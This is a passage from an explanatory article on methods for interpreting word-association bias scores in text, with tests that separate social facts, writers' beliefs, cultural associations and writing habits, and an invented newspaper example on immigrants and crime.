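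The 78% figure is less worrying than it looks because the measure of topic probably included gratitude itself. The program inferred topics from the words in the comments, and people express gratitude with words such as "thanks". An independence check is informative only if there is good reason to expect the things it compares to be unrelated.

Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers on measuring social concepts in text, published between 2020 and 2025. Eleven fully reported stability or agreement between raters, but only one showed convincing agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out topic, style and similar influences. The sample includes work on hate speech and classroom conversation, so these results aren't specific to association scores. They suggest that future reviews have two people code each paper independently.

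### Tests that separate the explanations

General checks can show that something is wrong with a score without showing what produced it. The table lists five tests that are more specific and the result each explanation predicts for them.

| Test | Facts about society | Writers' own beliefs | Shared cultural association | Writing habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter facts and beliefs together | Official figures predict the score best | Writers' stated views predict it best | The public's stereotypes predict it, whatever the writers think | None of these predicts it well |
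| Compare authors on one topic | Authors score alike | Scores vary with authors' views | Authors score alike | Scores vary with genre or house style |
| Remove quoted speech | Little change | Little change | Little change | A fall, if the habit is to quote certain people |
| Find a case where facts change before beliefs | The score follows the facts | The score changes when writers' beliefs do | The score may change later still | The score changes with style or genre |
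| Test readers | Readers notice the association | Readers notice it | Readers notice it | Readers may miss it or take the opposite meaning |

The first test is a partial correlation, which Garg and colleagues' data allow. It shows how well workforce shares and stereotype ratings each predict word associations in the text when the other is held constant. Researchers need accurate measures of both, because the predictor with more measurement error will look less important than it is. To separate writers' beliefs from their culture's, researchers would also have to survey the writers, which they can rarely do.

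Comparing authors works best when they describe the same events or people. Ash and colleagues' scores for individual judges come close to this, because courts assign cases roughly at random. Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, instead matched each biography with that of a similar person from a comparison group, using Wikipedia's categories for traits such as occupation. The words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club" before matching, and "he", "his", "himself" and "wife" afterwards. Biographies of Asian Americans were longer on average than the comparison biographies before matching (738 words against 711), but shorter than their matches (792 against 854).

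Field and colleagues acknowledge that even matched articles can't always separate editors' bias from inequality in society. Comparing articles about the same people in different languages helps. For 912 matched pairs of people with articles in both English and Spanish, the Spanish articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, compared with 824 for their matches, while the English articles showed no significant difference. Differences in the people's lives are unlikely to explain a gap that appears only in Spanish. It more probably comes from the editors or from what they expect Spanish speakers to want to read.

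Removing quoted speech takes more than deleting everything inside quotation marks, because news articles also quote people indirectly, as in "police said that thefts had risen". In the articles analysed in *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023), 7,928 sentences were direct quotations and 6,564 were indirect ones. Deleting only the direct quotations would leave 45% of these sentences in the corpus.

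The fourth test requires a period when society changed quickly. As Morikawa (2025) explains in *学校，勉強，知性*, the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway argues that cultural beliefs lag behind social change, so people interpret new conditions through old ideas. American education is a promising case because women caught up with men and then overtook them. Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023) used it in *School, Studying, and Smarts* to study gender stereotypes in 200 million words of print media from 1930 to 2009. If scores only reflected who was in college, they should have moved towards women as enrolment did. A delay would point to beliefs or culture, unless print was lagging behind opinion.

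Reader tests can show that an association is more than a product of how the words were counted, but they can't show where it came from. Readers may also see an association because they already expect it. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* suggests a harder test, in which the text links men with nursing and researchers check whether readers notice.

People can notice an association without being influenced by it. In *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler (2026) had 2,139 people in Germany each read one of 638 real news articles that mentioned Turks or Greeks. They scored each article by whether words near the group's name suggested admiration or fear. Each additional point towards admiration made readers rate the group 0.67 points more favourably on a 101-point scale. The researchers detected no effect on readers'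 IAT results, fear of the group or willingness to approach its members. The effect on ratings was about 0.03 standard deviations, well below the 0.1 they had set as the smallest effect of interest, though they call it nontrivial.

### A newspaper that links immigrants with crime

An invented newspaper illustrates the limits of such tests. The score is the base-2 logarithm of how much more often "crime" appears near "immigrants" than near "residents".

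| Version of the corpus | Score | "Crime" near "immigrants", compared with "residents" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.30 | 23% more often |
| Without quotations | 0.18 | 13% more often |
| Without quotations, and with topics matched | 0.12 | 9% more often |

The first score supports the claim that "crime" appears near "immigrants" more often than near "residents" in the newspaper's text. It does not show that immigrants commit more crime or that the journalists think they do.

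Removing the quotations lowers the score by 40%. Before interpreting this drop, the researcher should instead delete the same amount of unquoted text at random and confirm that the score stays near 0.30. If it does, a large part of the association came from people the journalists quoted, such as police officers and politicians, and the full score is a poor measure of what the journalists believe. The newspaper may still share responsibility for the association, because its staff chose whom to quote and its readers saw the quotations.

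Next, the researcher compares articles of the same kind, such as court reports that mention immigrants with court reports that mention residents. The score falls by another third, so part of the association came from the kinds of article in which immigrants appear. Immigrants might be in court more often, police might arrest them more readily, or editors might prefer to cover their trials. Matching removes all three influences without showing which of them contributed to the score. If the researcher wants to measure bias in what editors choose to cover, the matched score leaves it out.

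How much the score falls at each step also depends on the order of the steps, because court reports contain many quotations. If the researcher had matched topics first, the score might have fallen from 0.30 to 0.16, and topics would seem to explain 0.14 instead of 0.06.

These two steps leave the last 0.12 unexplained. It would be a mistake to call it the journalists' prejudice, because it could come from indirect quotations, differences between court reports that the matching missed, or a habit of mentioning where defendants come from only when they are foreign. Articles that deny any link between immigrants and crime would also add to it. It could also be due to chance. For a score of 0.12 to be statistically significant, the matched articles would need roughly 1,100 windows that pair "crime" with each of the two words.

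A researcher could compare the newspaper's coverage with court records. If immigrants were 10% of the people convicted of burglary in the city but 20% of the convicted burglars in the newspaper, the paper would be covering their cases disproportionately. To look for differences between journalists, the researcher could compare how different reporters covered the same trials. The researcher could then read the passages in which "crime" appears near "immigrants" and note who makes the connection and whether the reporter accepts it.
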